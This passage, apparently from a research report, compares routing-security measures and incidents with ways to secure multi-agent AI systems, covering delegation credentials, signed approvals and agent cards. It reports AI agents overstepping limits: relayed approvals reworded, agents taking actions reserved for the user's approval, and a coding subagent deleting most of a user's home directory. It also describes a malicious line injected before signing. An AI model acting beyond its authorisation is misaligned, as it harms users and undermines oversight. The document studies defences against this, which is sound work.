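A signature on every message would not reveal this. A signature covers the exact characters of a message, and checking it shows only that the holder of a key signed those characters. When the procurement agent rewords the approval, the earlier signatures do not cover the new message, and the agent's own signature proves only that it wrote the new sentence. A receipt could link the two versions, but hashing does not compare meanings, so the hash of a faithful summary is no more similar to the original's hash than that of a misleading one.

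In BGPsec, each network adds to the path without changing the earlier entries, so the recipient can still check the earlier signatures. Agents could similarly forward the director's original signed instructions alongside any summary.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on the small model Qwen3-8B. An orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and passed it to other agents, which made a decision. In some runs, the orchestrator had to copy each requirement word for word and add a condition that software could test. Ordinary code then checked the final decision against these conditions. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

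| What the orchestrator passed on | No attacker | Requirement altered on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Structured fields | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Testable list, unsigned | 14.6% | 79.2% |
| Testable list, signed | 14.6% | 0% |

When there was no attacker, the signature did not affect how often requirements were broken. The improvement in those runs came from the testable conditions, and much of it consisted of refusals. With the signed list, the system declined to act 39.6% of the time. When somebody altered the list, the signature exposed the change but could not restore the original, so the system completed none of those tasks.

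The signed list was also accurate only if the orchestrator had interpreted the request correctly. A single malicious line that reached the orchestrator before signing raised the rate of broken requirements from 14.6% to 37.5%. On another small model, gemma-4-12b, the rate rose from 16.7% to 97.2%. In all of these failures, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

### How limits disappear without an attacker

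*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift", meaning that a limit stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in a prompt or summary. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in 600 office tasks with no attacker. Each task included some work for the agents to do and other actions that required the user's approval. In one, the agents had to check and prepare pending payments, but not issue them.

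On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and a group of equal peers did so in 0.7%. The rate rose to 2.7% with one level of supervisors, 11.7% with two, and 19.8% with three. Supervisors also helped teams complete more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the peer groups.

More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, regardless of the number of levels. Adding levels gave agents that had never received the limit more opportunities to act, but it did not make losses more common. The deeper teams also had more agents and handoffs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

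Teams with supervisors took reserved actions more often when a strong model led a weaker one than when every agent ran on the same model. The rate was 24.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran on Sol and about 9.4% when every agent ran on Nano. Sol often left limits out of its instructions but rarely overstepped them itself, whereas Nano was more likely to do whatever the instructions seemed to allow.

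Xu and colleagues connect this result to an incident in July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

One remedy is to put the limits in a credential that an agent can narrow but not widen. *DelegateGuard* (2026) starts with the user's authorisation, which sets the purpose, the permitted operations, where data may go and how many times agents may delegate the work. An agent can pass on all or part of this authority. In a signed delegation chain, the payment would work like this:

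1. The director signs a credential that lets the orchestrator arrange payments of up to $10,000 to the supplier for the March order, after delivery.
2. The orchestrator signs a credential for the procurement agent with the same limits or tighter ones.
3. The procurement agent does the same for the accounts agent.
4. The payment tool checks every signature back to the director and confirms that no credential is wider than the one before it.

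The agents can still shorten their messages, because the tool takes the limits from the credentials. The same rule applies in the RPKI, where a holder can certify only addresses within its own certificate.

However, narrowing can go too far. Xu and colleagues tested a policy that agents passed down the chain and could tighten at each handoff. It stopped all reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The supervisors withheld too much because they could not predict what the agents below them would need.

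Rules based on the user's original request worked better. In this version, a separate agent read the request and wrote one rule for each tool, and software checked every call against those rules, whatever the supervisors had said. This reduced reserved actions with every model, blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points. It did not stop every reserved action, partly because the experiment automatically approved any call that the software referred to the user.

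*Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps the chain but takes the narrowing away from the agents. Software calculates each agent's authority as

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*ᵣₒₗₑ(*pᵢ*)

An agent *pᵢ* may therefore do something only if the previous agent could do it and its own role allows it. The supervisor no longer has to guess, although somebody still has to define the roles well.

Spending limits need a further rule because agents can use them up. If the orchestrator gave two procurement agents credentials for $10,000 each, neither credential would exceed the director's limit, but together the agents could spend $20,000. *Concordat* (2026) prevents this by subtracting any amount an agent hands over from that agent's own allowance. An early version of its software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its allowance by handing one over. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed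 Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the transfer a single step, so that a crash cannot leave both agents with the same money.

A limit that nobody enforces offers much less protection. In Prakash's protocol, a task can come with a contract that sets a budget, a deadline and a limit on how many times agents may delegate it. An agent that does not understand contracts carries out the task anyway. The sender then checks the budget and deadline when the result arrives, which could be too late if the task was to make a payment.

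### What developers tell their models about relayed approvals

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude covers a case almost identical to the procurement agent's message. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself. Delegation cannot expand the authority to approve. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible.

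The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a broader rule. Tool outputs and quoted text carry no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information unless a user or developer has given the source authority. If nobody has given the procurement agent that authority and its message arrives as a tool output, the model should treat its statement that the director approved the payment only as information.

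Both rules would lead the accounts agent to look for better evidence, but neither provides that evidence. They also depend on the model following its training, whereas a tool gate can block the payment even if the model doesn't follow its training.

### The routing remedies beside those for agents

An approval passed on without its conditions resembles a route leak. The source is genuine, but an intermediary has extended what the approval permits. Each of the three routing remedies for false paths and leaks has a rough counterpart for agents.

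| Routing remedy | Counterpart for agents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BGPsec: each network signs the path it passes on | Signed receipts or a signed delegation chain | A signer can misstate the meaning of a message or misuse authority it really has |
| ASPA: each network publishes a list of its providers | A signed list of the agents that may relay the director's approvals | An agent on the list can leave out a condition |
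| RFC 9234: a marker stops a route from going further than it should | A limit on how many times agents may delegate a task | An agent within the limit can misread the task |

A delegation limit in a signed credential could be stronger than the unsigned routing marker, because an agent that removed the limit would invalidate the signature.

A list of approved relays would be weaker for agents than ASPA is for networks. ASPA can expose a leak because a route's path lists every network it has supposedly crossed. A summary may not name the agents that handled it, so the payment tool could apply the list only if each agent also had to sign the approval it passed on.

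## Who issues the credentials, and what if they are wrong?

A payment tool that checks the finance director's signature has to get the director's key from somewhere. If an attacker supplied the key, the tool will accept the attacker's approvals and reject the director's. Signed agent cards, delegation chains and ROAs have the same weakness, because each depends on whoever issued the first credential in the chain.

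### Why addresses have natural trust anchors

There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) IPv4 addresses, and no two organisations can hold the same one. The regional registries that allocate them are also the RPKI's trust anchors. *Routing Security Landscape* (Madory, 2025) lists all five: AFRINIC, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and RIPE NCC.

For almost any block, one of these registries therefore has a record of who received it. The registry can sign a certificate after checking its own files, without having to investigate a claim about the outside world.

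Nobody allocates the authority to instruct agents in this way. Each company decides for itself who may approve its payments. An agent's abilities are harder still to certify, because no allocation makes an agent a good translator and an issuer would have to test it. Several existing institutions could still issue some of the credentials:

| Possible issuer | What it can vouch for | What it cannot vouch for |
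|---|---|---|
| Domain name system, with web certificates | A card or key came from whoever controls a given domain | Who that is, how well their agent works, or which of their staff may spend money |
| Employer's identity system | A key belongs to the finance director, who may approve payments up to a limit | Anyone at another company |
| Agent registry | An agent's owner registered it, and it passed whatever test the registry ran | How the agent behaves after its owner changes its model or instructions |
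| Platform, such as a chat service | A message came from a particular account | Whether the account's owner still controls it, or who the same person is elsewhere |

The employer is the closest equivalent to an address registry, because a company creates the director's authority over its money and can certify it from its own records. It is harder for a supplier's agent that receives an order to decide whether a key really belongs to the company. Domain names are the most likely way to link the two, since agents already publish their cards, and often their keys, on their owners' websites. Domain names also have a single hierarchy, in which a registry for each ending, such as .com, records who holds each name.

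### Orange Spain, 2024

On 3 January 2024, an intruder logged in to Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC with the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a public leak of stolen credentials. According to *Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024), the account had no second login check, so the password alone let the intruder sign ROAs for Spain's second-largest mobile operator. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs what happened after the login.

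The intruder spent the morning experimenting. One ROA correctly named Orange as the origin of a /16, but its maximum length made many smaller Orange routes Invalid. More ROAs a few minutes later fixed all but one of them. The intruder also signed a ROA authorizing another network, AS49581, to originate the same /16. This had no effect, because Orange's routes still matched the correct ROAs.

At about 14:20 UTC the intruder signed ROAs that named AS49581 as the origin of two /12 blocks, each with just over a million addresses. This made more than a thousand of Orange's routes Invalid. Large carriers that reject Invalid routes dropped them, and the number of Orange routes in global circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400. Traffic to Orange fell sharply and did not begin to recover until just before 18:00, when Orange's engineers regained the account and signed correct ROAs.

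The false ROAs caused honest networks to reject genuine routes, so the attacker did not need to announce a false one. According to Madory, this was the first time anyone had used origin validation to cut off a network. Orange Spain had apparently never signed a ROA from this account before that day, so false credentials can harm a holder that has barely begun to use the system.

The repair also left over a thousand smaller routes Invalid until 8 January, because the new ROAs for the two /12 blocks had a maximum length of 12. Orange's larger routes kept those addresses reachable. RIPE NCC made two-factor authentication compulsory that March.

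An intruder with an administrator's account at the company in the payment example could do similar damage. Replacing the director's key would block every genuine approval and let the intruder approve payments.

### A forged request to a carrier, 2025

In July 2025 an attacker used forged documents and a lookalike domain name to impersonate a small Indonesian internet provider. A multinational carrier was deceived and connected the attacker under the provider's AS number. The records at APNIC, the regional internet registry, were correct, but the carrier failed to check them. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes the case, which APNIC investigated with its Latin American counterpart, LACNIC.

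The first sign of trouble was that a user's emails never arrived. Traffic for part of LACNIC's own address space was going to the wrong network, for about 20 minutes on 9 July, 15 minutes on 10 July and 5 minutes on 12 July. The attacker used the small provider's number only as a relay and put other networks' numbers behind it as the origins, chosen so that the routes would not be Invalid. Investigators at first suspected the small provider, which had taken no part.

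The carrier's failure to verify its customer and the loose ROAs that allowed smaller blocks to pass matter more than the lack of origin validation on other networks. LACNIC partly blames those networks, but the attacker had taken care to avoid an Invalid result, so validation probably would not have stopped the hijack. LACNIC advises carriers to call the contact listed in the registry before connecting a customer, and to refuse letters of authorisation because they are easy to forge.

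ASPA would have made the attack much harder. If the small provider had published a list of its real upstream providers, the multinational carrier would not have been on it, and the carrier's peers could have rejected the routes. The attacker would then have needed to change a signed record as well as deceive a sales department.

### The false NTT network, 2026

On 4 December 2026, Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* reported that a network named "NTT-Communications-Corporation" was announcing addresses that belonged to others. NTT, a large Japanese telecommunications group, had nothing to do with the network. The network, AS214432, had been registered as "ZLIDC", the name of a hosting business, until somebody renamed it in October.

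On 9 November, address blocks that their holders were not using began to reappear on the internet, some for only a few hours. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other abuse, counted 31 hijacked prefixes containing roughly 150,000 addresses. Two /16 blocks belonging to the German company Siemens accounted for 131,072 of them. The routes reached the wider internet through a Dutch network called Darkness Reigns and then Cogent, one of the largest carriers. Spamhaus notified Siemens, Darkness Reigns and Cogent on 12 November and had received no reply when it published.

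The AS number was genuine, and only the name was false. The RPKI does not certify names, so the false name could not make a route Valid. It could still mislead an engineer who looked up the number to check whether the announcement was plausible. An agent registry that lets owners choose their own display names would create the same risk for people and models. The agent Ash trusted a display name when it accepted a Discord user called "Chris" as its owner.

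### Softaculous, 2026

Softaculous makes Virtualizor, which hosting companies use to manage virtual machines. In August 2026 an attacker used a false route to obtain a genuine web certificate for Softaculous's domains, then used the route and the certificate to distribute a malicious update.

A certificate authority is an organisation whose certificates browsers accept as proof of a website's identity. Before issuing one, it checks that the applicant controls the domain. It typically gives the applicant a random value to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records, then looks for it there. The check is automatic and relies on the authority's request reaching the real site. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* describes how researchers exploited this to get false certificates from the five largest authorities.

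The attack on Softaculous combined several failures, which can be pieced together from Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) and from Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*:

1. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared with the path "6204 62390 24940". The last number belongs to Hetzner, the hosting company that holds the addresses. The middle one belongs to NexonHost, another hosting company, where the route probably started. An intruder or a customer may have been responsible.
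2. Hetzner was announcing only the surrounding /16, but its ROA allowed blocks as small as a /24. The false route was therefore Valid and had no competitor.
3. The attacker asked the certificate authority Let's Encrypt for a certificate covering 26 of Softaculous's domain names. The authority's check followed the false route to the attacker's server, which gave the expected answer.
4. Virtualizor installations that looked for updates reached the same server. It presented a valid certificate and sent them a malicious package.
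5. The installations accepted the package because the update software did not check for a signature from Softaculous.

When thieves diverted Amazon's DNS traffic in 2018, they had no valid certificate, so browsers warned their victims. Softaculous's customers got no warning when a false route diverted the company's traffic. The route also covered its billing site, so Softaculous told customers who had logged in there to change their passwords.

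Hetzner began announcing the /24 itself at 08:44 on 29 August, and the diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its route in the early afternoon. The false route returned at 19:55 and lasted until Hetzner announced the /24 again at 05:45 the next morning. According to Virtualizor, Hetzner acted only after Softaculous reported the hijack and repeatedly pressed for a response.

All 368 monitoring points that Virtualizor consulted carried the false route at some time. But the route was unstable, and in more than half of the ten-minute snapshots from the first night, only one point had it. An installation received the malicious package only if it checked for updates while its traffic was being diverted, and the company believes this happened to a handful of servers. It cannot list them, because their requests went to the attacker's server and never reached Softaculous's logs.

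### Checking a domain from several places

Let's Encrypt already had a defence against false routes. It makes the same check from several locations and issues a certificate only if enough of them agree. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, explain that this works only if the locations are diverse enough. If a false route reaches one region, a check from another still finds the real site, and the disagreement exposes the attack. Google reports that the method has stopped real hijacks that researchers ran as tests.

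It failed for Softaculous because the false /24 had no genuine /24 to compete with and spread almost everywhere. At a typical moment when the false route was up, about 72% of the monitoring points had it. If five checking locations each had an independent 72% chance of following it, all five would reach the attacker's server about 19% of the time. An attacker who failed could also apply again. Real locations are not independent, because many networks buy their connections from the same few carriers, so the chance of all five reaching the attacker's server was probably higher.

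Madory argues that the defence would have worked with a tighter ROA. The /24 would have been Invalid, many networks would have rejected it, and the checking locations would have got different results.

Checking from more locations does not help if the domain's records are false. In September 2026 attackers compromised the registries for domains ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). A check from any location would have found the attackers' records, so Google saw no reason to blame the certificate authorities. The news site iTnews counted 32 certificates issued within six days, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*.

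### What this means for agent cards

An agent card could be false for the same reasons, although this is an inference from how the systems fit together, since none of these attacks involved an agent. An orchestrator that fetches an unsigned card over the web relies on the site's certificate to authenticate the card. The certificate authority relied on DNS and routing to check who controlled the site. An attacker who diverts a translation company's traffic for long enough to get a certificate could therefore serve a false card over what the orchestrator would accept as a valid connection to the company's domain.

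The damage could outlast the false route if the attacker also changed the card's network address, as in a shadowing attack. An orchestrator that saved the card would keep sending contracts to the attacker even after the translation company's traffic returned to normal.

A signature would expose the false card only if the orchestrator had stored the translation company's key before the attack. The draft standard for signed web requests has a similar dependency, because an agent's provider publishes its keys at a web address. Virtualizor's updater could likewise have rejected the malicious package if the updater had shipped with Softaculous's key and checked every package against it.

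### Should a few issuers have this much power?

The strongest argument for central issuers is that somebody can correct a mistake. Orange's engineers had to regain only one account to restore service. After the attacks on the three domain registries, Google blocked the false certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the certificate authorities to revoke them for users of other software. Browser makers can also act against a careless issuer. Google announced that from about August 2025 Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from authorities that had repeatedly broken the industry's rules. If every company kept its own list of trusted agents, each would have to separately discover and remove a stolen key.

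The opposing argument is that one failure can affect everyone who relies on the issuer. Taiwan had ROAs for 98.5% of its IPv4 addresses when an outage lasting several hours caused all the ROAs to expire. Madory found no disruption to traffic. The routes presumably became NotFound, which networks accept, so Taiwan stayed connected but lost its protection against false routes.

A wrong record did more harm than Taiwan's missing ones. In March 2025 APNIC signed North Korea's first ROA, with a maximum length of 22, but the country's only internet provider announced four /24 blocks. *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (Madory, 2025) explains that all four became Invalid and the country's small internet went down.

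Issuers also make ordinary maintenance mistakes. APNIC's AS0 service publishes ROAs that name AS 0 to show that no network may originate certain addresses. For nearly 20 hours in March 2026, APNIC intermittently published expired copies of records in this service. APNIC's *Service Announcement* (2026) for 24 March says staff were slow to fix the problem partly because they assumed the monitoring was faulty. Less than two weeks later, the service's records expired altogether because a faulty setting had stopped the renewal reminder, according to APNIC's *Service Announcement* (2026) for 6 April.

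An outage like Taiwan's would be more disruptive for payments. A payment tool should refuse a request that has no valid record, so if the issuer's records all expired, every payment would stop. Longer-lasting credentials would reduce this risk but give a thief more time to use a stolen one. A company could compromise by allowing small payments on recently expired credentials and holding large payments for a person to check.

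Revocation can also disrupt honest users. In 2026 the certificate authority HARICA found that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy. According to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), industry rules required HARICA to revoke them within five days, although the users had done nothing wrong. A second breach then forced some administrators to replace certificates they had just renewed. If an agent registry revoked credentials on this scale, companies could lose working agents at short notice.

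Issuers can use the power to revoke credentials to exclude companies. A platform that both certified agents and sold its own could withdraw a competitor's credentials, and a government could order a registry to do the same to a foreign company. Concern about this kind of exclusion may have slowed adoption of the RPKI. In early 2025, ROAs covered only 2.5% of traffic to China, and Madory suggested "trust issues" as a possible reason. Kentik reports that China's national registry has since issued ROAs on a large scale.

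Having several issuers limits the power of each, but it also gives an attacker more places to apply. The false certificates of September 2026 came from at least three authorities, according to CircleID. Requiring two issuers to agree would be safer only if they checked different evidence. Two certificate authorities that consulted the same falsified DNS records would probably both have approved the attackers' requests. For a large payment, a company could require both a valid web certificate and a key that the supplier handed over in person when they signed the contract.

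## How quickly have these checks been adopted?

In 2000 Stephen Kent, Charles Lynn and Karen Seo published Secure BGP, a design in which address holders had certificates and every network signed the routes it passed on. It took until 2024 for half of all IPv4 routes to have even a signed record of their origin. Standards for agent credentials are at a much earlier stage, and the main protocols leave most of the checks optional.

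### From Secure BGP to ASPA

The standards came long before widespread use. According to IPinfo, the IETF began work on the RPKI in 2006, and the registries issued their first certificates in 2011. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) counts 50 standards documents for the system's core components.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Kent, Lynn and Seo publish Secure BGP |
| 2006 | The IETF starts work on the RPKI |
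| 2011 | Regional registries begin issuing certificates |
| 2012–2013 | The IETF publishes the RPKI's architecture and the rules for origin validation |
| 2017 | BGPsec becomes a proposed standard |
| 2019 | AT&T starts rejecting Invalid routes from its peers |
| Late 2023 | ROAs cover most IPv6 routes |
| May 2024 | ROAs cover most IPv4 routes |
| January 2026 | ARIN, the North American registry, fully supports ASPA records, after RIPE NCC in 2025 |
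| April–July 2026 | China signs ROAs for most of its routes |

The two dates for majority coverage come from Madory and Snijders.

ASPA has started faster than ROAs did. In a review of 2025 for APNIC (2026), Job Snijders found that the number of networks with an ASPA record had grown from 87 to 556 in a year, about 0.5% of all networks. By mid-November 2026 there were 4,139 records. Much of the speed is probably because operators can publish ASPA records using the registry accounts, repositories and software that already exist for ROAs. But these figures count only published records. Snijders reported that several open-source routing projects could already check paths against them, while commercial router makers were said to be still working on it.

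### What the figures count

Most monitors measure signing by the share of routes that are Valid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts each distinct pair of prefix and origin that reaches a collection point in Oregon, according to its *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*. IPinfo counts prefixes seen by any of several hundred routers, so its percentages are not directly comparable with NIST's. IPinfo also publishes a count by address, which gives large blocks more weight.

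The number of networks that reject Invalid routes is harder to measure, because they do so privately. APNIC Labs (2024) uses a test destination that Cloudflare announces with an Invalid route. Online advertisements prompt about ten million devices a day to try to reach it, and the score is the share that fail. Cloudflare connects directly to many networks, so a carrier in between less often rejects the route on the user's behalf.

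In *RoVista+*, Chung (2026) tried to separate networks that check routes themselves from those that a provider protects. His team announced its own prefix and published a correct ROA for it. The team also ran the repository, so it could send a conflicting ROA to one validation server at a time, and routers that relied on that server would then treat the route as Invalid. If a network stopped answering, either it or one of its providers had rejected the route. Networks behind the same provider lost contact at the same moment, while those that did their own checking lost it at different times because their routers updated on separate schedules.

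APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives global figures for signing and rejection, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* has a later count for ASPA.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes that are Valid | February 2026 | 60.3% | APNIC |
| Routed prefixes that are Valid | September 2026 | 70.3% | IPinfo |
| IPv4 addresses in Valid routes | September 2026 | 65.0% | IPinfo |
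| Test points that could not reach an Invalid route | February 2026 | 26.6% | APNIC |
| Networks that a check protects, their own or a provider's | From May 2025 | 13.5% (2,942 of 21,827) | Chung |
| Networks that check for themselves | From May 2025 | 5.2% (1,127 of 21,827) | Chung |
| Networks with an ASPA record | July 2026 | 2.54% | Ipregistry |

Estimates of how many networks run these checks vary widely. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites studies with figures ranging from several hundred to more than three thousand.

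IPinfo found that Invalid routes barely spread, despite the low figures for rejection. Nearly half of them reach only one of the routers that IPinfo monitors, and among those with the wrong origin, 71% do. This is probably because the networks that check routes include many of the largest. A false route usually has to cross a large carrier to travel far, so a few carriers that reject it can keep it from reaching thousands of networks that don't check. When Chung's team made its route Invalid for Comcast, a large American provider, 94 networks lost contact at once.

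A simple count of Invalid routes can make a country look far worse than it is. In Spain, 28.2% of IPv4 prefixes were Invalid in September, the highest share of any country. When IPinfo counted addresses instead and weighted each route by how many routers saw it, Spain's share fell to 0.057%.

Some traffic still heads for Invalid origins. Tian and colleagues found that the share of traceroutes doing so fell only from 17.9% in their first seven rounds of measurement to 14.0% in the last seven.

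### Why operators sign before they check

Suppose AS64500's operator signs a ROA. This takes little effort, but it stops a false route only where another network rejects that route. If AS64502 starts rejecting Invalid routes, its customers are less likely to reach an impostor, but much of the benefit goes to AS64500, which pays AS64502 nothing. AS64502 also takes a risk. If a website's owner makes a mistake in a ROA, AS64502's customers may lose access to the site, and they will probably blame AS64502 because a competitor's customers can still reach it.

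APNIC gives similar reasons for the gap. Operators see ROAs as low-risk and have good tools for creating them, but they put off rejecting invalid routes because they fear dropping legitimate traffic and have old systems for setting up customers' connections. In Indonesia, ROAs covered 90.6% of IPv4 routes by late 2025, but the measured rejection rate was just over 22%. The gap was wider in Saudi Arabia in 2024, when APNIC Labs put signing at 90% and rejection at zero.

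The order of adoption varies by region. In ARIN's region, the measured rejection rate was 61.3% in February 2026, while Gorman's *Routing Security Update* reports that only 54% of announced IPv4 blocks registered there were Valid. The two percentages have different units, but they suggest that a region where several large carriers check routes can move ahead on rejection before many of its address holders have signed.

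In a keynote at an ARIN meeting, Leslie Daigle of the Global Cyber Alliance called internet security a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all took part but each has too little reason to go first. Small networks have a further reason to wait because a provider that checks protects them at no cost. Many networks that check have done little to make the check reliable. Chung found that 52% of those that check relied on a single validation server, although Bush's guidance had recommended several since 2014.

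### What changed operators' behaviour

AT&T's decision in 2019 made every ROA more useful, because a false route that conflicted with one could no longer reach AT&T's customers through its peers. It also gave address holders more reason to correct faulty ROAs, because they lose visitors from every large carrier that rejects Invalid routes. A network that starts checking later is less likely to lose customers, because its competitors' customers cannot reach the affected sites either. APNIC observes that a country's measured rejection rate can rise quickly after a few major carriers turn on the check.

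Registries made signing easier by running the certificate system for their members. Of the 8,403 organisations that had signed up for ARIN's RPKI services by early 2026, 98% used the hosted version, in which ARIN issues the certificates and publishes the records. New sign-ups rose from 727 in 2021 to 1,839 in 2025. But about 15% of the registered organisations had never created a ROA.

Commercial pressure also helped. According to an ARIN leaflet (2026), a growing number of internet providers will do business only with organisations that have deployed the RPKI. Deployment benefits other networks, and these providers now make it a condition of getting connected. Gorman lists such requirements among the reasons for the recent growth.

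Governments have mostly encouraged adoption rather than required it. In September 2024, the White House published a roadmap that urged federal agencies to sign ROAs. In the year to early 2026, the share of government organisations in ARIN's region that had registered for the RPKI rose from 7.6% to 20.0%. But the share of their address space covered by a ROA rose only from 4.9% to 6.9%, so most of the new participants either held little space or had signed ROAs for little of it.

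Operators have also made voluntary agreements. China Telecom, which had caused several major leaks, joined one called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in late 2020. Kentik notes that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecoms company since. However, ROAs covered almost none of China's routes for another five years.

### China, 2026

From April 2026 China's national registry, CNNIC, published ROAs for the country's main providers, and coverage rose from 4% to 81% by July. Kentik found that the number of entries routers received from CNNIC's ROAs grew from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July, while the number of AS numbers they authorised rose from 290 to 806. China Mobile's backbone network alone went from 100 entries to 20,761.

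China accounted for almost 60% of the worldwide growth in the year to September, according to IPinfo's count by address. Outside China, the share of IPv4 addresses in Valid routes rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, a slightly smaller rise than the year before. The global figures therefore combine a sudden rise in China with slow growth elsewhere, although a few other countries also rose quickly. Egypt, for example, went from 23% to 99%.

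Signing could spread this quickly because a few companies hold most of China's addresses and one registry could publish records for all of them. Kentik does not explain why CNNIC acted when it did. The figures cover only signing and do not show whether Chinese networks reject Invalid routes. The first to benefit may therefore have been Chinese address holders whose routes cross foreign carriers that reject Invalid routes.

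Attackers may have adapted to the new ROAs. The two networks that hijacked Chinese carriers' addresses in 2026 began forging the rightful origin on 19 July. By then, ROAs covered most Chinese routes and would have made many of the hijackers' earlier announcements Invalid. The timing does not prove that the ROAs prompted the change.

### Agent standards in late 2026

Agent protocols already contain many of the parts that a system of credentials needs. What they mostly lack is a requirement to use them.

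| Protocol or draft | What it requires | What it leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Encrypted connections in production, and authentication by whatever method an agent's card specifies | Whether the card specifies any method, and whether anyone signs the card |
| MCP, November 2025 version | If a web-based server uses MCP's authorisation rules, it must accept only access tokens issued for that server | Whether to use those rules at all |
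| IETF draft on signed web requests | A signature over the target site and a validity period | A signature over the request's contents |

MCP's rule about tokens matters when an agent uses several tools. Without it, a malicious tool could reuse an agent's token with another service. But the rule covers access to a tool and doesn't verify the tool's description of itself.

The IETF draft comes from Web Bot Auth, a working group the IETF set up in 2025 so that websites could recognise automated visitors.

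NIST has concentrated on guidance. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In August, Fisher (2026) opened a NIST blog series with *Back to the Future*, which argues for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out principles for those systems. Blog posts are not binding, but companies and government buyers often copy NIST's recommendations into contracts, where they become compulsory.

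### Who gains from checking an agent's credentials?

In the payment example, the company owns the procurement agent, the accounts agent and the money. It can make the payment tool reject any request without the director's signature, and it gets the full benefit immediately, whatever other companies do. A network operator's own checks cannot protect it fully, because the false routes that harm it usually spread through networks it does not control.

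Checks between different companies' agents face an adoption problem similar to routing's, because each side has a reason to wait for the other. A translation company gains little from signing its agent card if orchestrators ignore signatures. An orchestrator that refused unsigned cards would lose access to every honest agent that hadn't signed its card, just as a network that rejected all NotFound routes in 2014 would have lost most of the internet.

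The incentives to check claims are better with AI agents than in routing. A company that checks a supplier's credentials before paying protects its own money, whereas a network that rejects a false route mostly protects somebody else's addresses. Refusing a payment usually causes only a delay. There is also less to replace, since researchers found only 310 valid public A2A cards.

A few large platforms could have the same effect as AT&T and the other carriers. If a major marketplace listed only agents with signed cards, owners would have to sign their cards to sell there, and orchestrators could start requiring signatures without losing many suppliers. However, the marketplace's operator would have to be willing to list fewer agents at first than a competitor that accepted everyone.

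### Would a mandate now fix poor designs in place?

A law or procurement rule could end the waiting, but it could also commit everyone to a bad design. For example, if a regulator had required BGPsec in 2017, operators would have paid for a system that helps little until almost everyone uses it, and engineers might have worked less on ASPA, which needs far fewer participants. Similarly, the maximum length in ROAs seemed convenient in 2012, but attackers have since exploited it several times, and engineers now advise address holders to avoid it in most cases.

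Flaws can also take years to find. *The Fault in Our Drafts* examines vulnerabilities in the RPKI's specifications and software fourteen years after the first standard. It cites a measurement in which one program, Routinator, made up 72% of the validation software in use. A mandate that pushed every company towards one tool for checking agents' credentials would create a similar dependence.

But waiting also makes designs harder to change, because more systems come to depend on them. BGP spread before anyone had added a way to check its claims, and by the time Kent, Lynn and Seo proposed one, operators could not replace the protocol without disrupting the internet. Agents could reach the same point if thousands of companies connect them through unsigned cards and unverified approvals.

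A mandate need not specify a format. It could require software to verify an authorised person's approval before an agent makes a large payment, and let companies decide how. Standards bodies can also catch some mistakes before anyone has to rely on a design. The IETF group responsible for the RPKI, for example, now publishes a standard only after several independent implementations have worked together.

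The case for acting early is therefore strongest for payments and other actions where it is already clear who should approve them. It is much weaker for claims about an agent's abilities. Nobody has yet settled what a certificate for a good translation agent should test, so requiring agents to hold one could make a poor test a legal requirement.

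## Can judgement or monitoring catch what credentials miss?

A credential can only verify what somebody has recorded. Amazon's ROAs made the false route in the Celer Bridge hijack Valid, but an experienced engineer might have wondered why a small British hosting company was carrying Amazon's traffic. An AI agent might notice the same thing before it accepts a route, and outsiders who watch the routing system might notice it afterwards.

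### Replaying the Celer Bridge hijack

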